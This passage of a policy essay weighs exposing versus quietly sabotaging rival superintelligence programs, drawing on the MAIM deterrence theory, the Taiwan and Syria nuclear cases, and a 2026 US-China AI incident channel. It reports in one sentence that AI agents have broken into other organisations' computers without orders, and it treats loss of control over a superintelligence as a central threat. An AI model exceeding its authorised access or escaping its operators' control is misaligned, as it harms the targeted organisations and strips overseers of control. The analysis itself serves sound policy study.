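Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons to think that *K* is enormous. First, a country that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear forces no longer protected them. It might, for instance, find a way to locate every missile submarine at sea. They compare this advantage to the conquistadors' over the Aztecs. Second, the owner might lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, including its own.

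*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with senior national security figures, explores the submarine example. It calculates that if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, a decade would bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. By then, the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would still not have made its first deployment.

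This scenario is imagined. Pruet and colleagues found no consensus among security experts about what powerful AI will require of them, and nobody they interviewed was confident they could predict the future. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told them that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well those forces absorb it. If he is right, a country could have the best model for some time without dominating anyone, and *K* would be modest.

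*K* would also be smaller if other countries were close behind. Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating the best Chinese one in a direct comparison. But a narrow gap today is weak evidence that the gap will stay narrow, because automated AI research could widen it within months.

How much imitators matter also depends on why *K* is large. If the danger is lasting dominance by whoever finishes first, latecomers add little to it. But if any superintelligence might escape control, an imitator that finishes is as dangerous as the original violator. The expected harm from a reactive violation is then *K* multiplied by the imitator's chance of finishing. At a 10 percent chance of reversal, exposure would be better than silence only if each imitator had less than about an 11 percent chance of finishing. People who fear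 losing control of AI therefore have particular reason to worry about setting off imitators, though they also have strong reason to want the first program stopped.

### Sabotage in place of exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a threatened rival to act, whatever it says in public. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should deter it.

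"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of escalating responses. A rival starts by spying on the project. It then tries covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with the training so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, missile strikes on datacentres, and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is hard. Burying a datacentre could make it take three to five times as long to build, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

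The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that rivals would act. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It never did, although China did not yet have a bomb to retaliate with. An attack on a Chinese or American datacentre today would be an attack on a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that sabotage can stay well short of war. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, and they want governments to develop better cyberattacks, make clear what each step of escalation means, and put large datacentres far from cities.

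Arnold, whose main objection is that rivals cannot observe each other's progress well enough, also warns of a spiral. If China believes that the United States is about to attack its AI projects, it has a reason to attack first. The Americans, knowing this, have a reason to attack even earlier. A government that fears sabotage also has an incentive to understate its progress, perhaps through disinformation, which makes misjudgements more likely.

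Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on spying alone. AI systems might eventually inspect facilities and report only whether one was creating a destabilising model, without revealing its secrets, though they admit this is speculative. Arnold objects that such tools might arrive only after progress towards superintelligence has passed critical thresholds, but he still thinks MAIM is a necessary starting point.

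Sabotage may also only delay a project. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's enrichment plant, as an example of covert sabotage. It is thought to have wrecked about a thousand centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that delay has value. They say the standoff may postpone superintelligence, and they don't intend it to last for decades.

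MAIM requires little openness about violations. Each government must know that its rivals are ready to attack, but the attacks can be secret. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover and limits the diplomatic damage. Other countries might never hear about the program or the attack.

### Taiwan and Syria

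Governments have stopped nuclear programs with very little publicity. Taiwan became interested in a bomb after China's 1964 test. In the 1970s American officials found signs that it was preparing to extract plutonium, and in 1976, under American pressure, Taiwan promised to give up reprocessing. About ten years later it was secretly building another small reprocessing plant.

The CIA had an informant, Chang Hsien-yi, who was deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute. In January 1988 it brought him to the United States. American officials then demanded that Taiwan stop the work, and Taiwan, which relied on American arms and reactor fuel, agreed to dismantle the plant and shut down its largest research reactor. American newspapers reported the story in March, by which time the two governments had largely settled the matter. (Carnegie and Carson count the case as publicised, under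 their broad definition of the word.)

Israel used force against Syria and then kept quiet about it. In 2007 its intelligence services obtained photographs of a reactor Syria was building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Prime Minister Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush preferred to expose the reactor and apply diplomatic pressure, because his agencies were sure it was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons program. Olmert thought diplomacy would give Syria time to finish.

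Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September. Israel would not say what it had hit, and it censored Israeli reporting of the strike. Israeli officials reasoned that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would be less likely to retaliate if nobody humiliated him. Assad did not retaliate, and his government denied there had been a reactor and cleared the site. The United States published its evidence in April 2008, but Israel did not confirm the strike until March 2018.

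In both cases, the enforcer was silent about a program it did not intend to tolerate. An outsider who heard nothing from Washington in January 1988 might have concluded that the Americans did not know about Taiwan's program or did not mind it. Silence about an undeclared AI program would be just as hard to interpret.

### An easier way back

Quiet enforcement made it easier for Taiwan and Syria to back down. Taiwan could maintain that its research had always been peaceful, and Assad could avoid a war by claiming he had lost nothing important. Backing down would be even easier for an AI developer, which could say it had cancelled a model because it was too expensive or not good enough.

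However, a government that does not admit to a program also makes no public promises about it. Taiwan's 1976 assurance did not prevent a second attempt, which the United States learned about from a well-placed spy. In 1995, after China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the island's president, Lee Teng-hui, said Taiwan should study the nuclear question again, but he soon added that it would definitely not build weapons. Syria let international inspectors visit the bombed site in June 2008, after its own workers had cleared it, and then refused further access.

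Quiet enforcement also does less to deter others. In the example above, hiding a successful intervention adds 0.15 expected violations, because the five bystanders never see the violator back down. That increase is small compared with the benefit of stopping a program with a large *K*, but an enforcer that always worked in secret would cause it every time.

International inspectors may lose evidence too. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, complained that the United States had withheld its information about the Syrian reactor and that Israel had bombed the site before his agency could investigate. The agency concluded only in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

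The loss would be greater with superintelligence, because nobody has agreed which programs are forbidden. Governments might work out what a vague rule forbids by watching which programs others object to, but they would learn nothing from sabotage that stayed secret. Even the developer might not learn much if a rival secretly ruined a training run, since it could blame its own software and start again. To deter a second attempt, the saboteur would have to tell the developer, at least in private, what it had objected to.

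### A private line between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel that might carry such a message. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" is its new term for AI. China's State Council used the same words with "AI" in place of "SI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI.

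Huxiu connects the agreement to a near miss that CNN had reported days earlier. In the spring, a chatbot used by American military intelligence wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship as nuclear weapons components for Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst caught the mistake. Neither government has said that the incident led to the channel, and Huxiu infers the connection from the dates. Still, a private question might have cleared up the accusation.

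Accounts differ on whether the channel is working yet. Chen's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report from early October, reported that Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said he understood that it had already started. A week earlier, Huxiu had described it as still a concept. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it. Bessent's account deserves the most weight because he leads the American side.

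Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the agreement rests on one side's account, much like the Nixon-Meir understanding. The two governments scheduled the next round of AI talks for 27 November, again under Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

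Either government could use the channel to tell the other privately what it had found, without provoking its own public. The accused government could then explain itself or stop without admitting anything.

But its stated purpose is to let each side warn the other about serious incidents. Huxiu describes it as a way to handle collisions while the race continues, and reports that the two sides have not agreed on who decides what counts as a serious threat. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, it was still unclear in mid-November whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion, and who would be at each end of the line.

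A government that had sabotaged a rival's datacentre could even use the channel to blame a runaway AI agent. The claim would be plausible, because companies' AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers without orders, and the rival would have no quick way to check it.

A better model from the Cold War is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 so that officials could privately raise suspicions about arms control violations. Soviet officials complained there that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view, and the Americans eventually stopped using the shelters. Private talks did not settle everything. In 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of building a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

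The commission worked as well as it did because both sides could cite treaties they had signed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Until one exists, an American official who used the new line to complain about a Chinese superintelligence program could not name a rule that China had broken.
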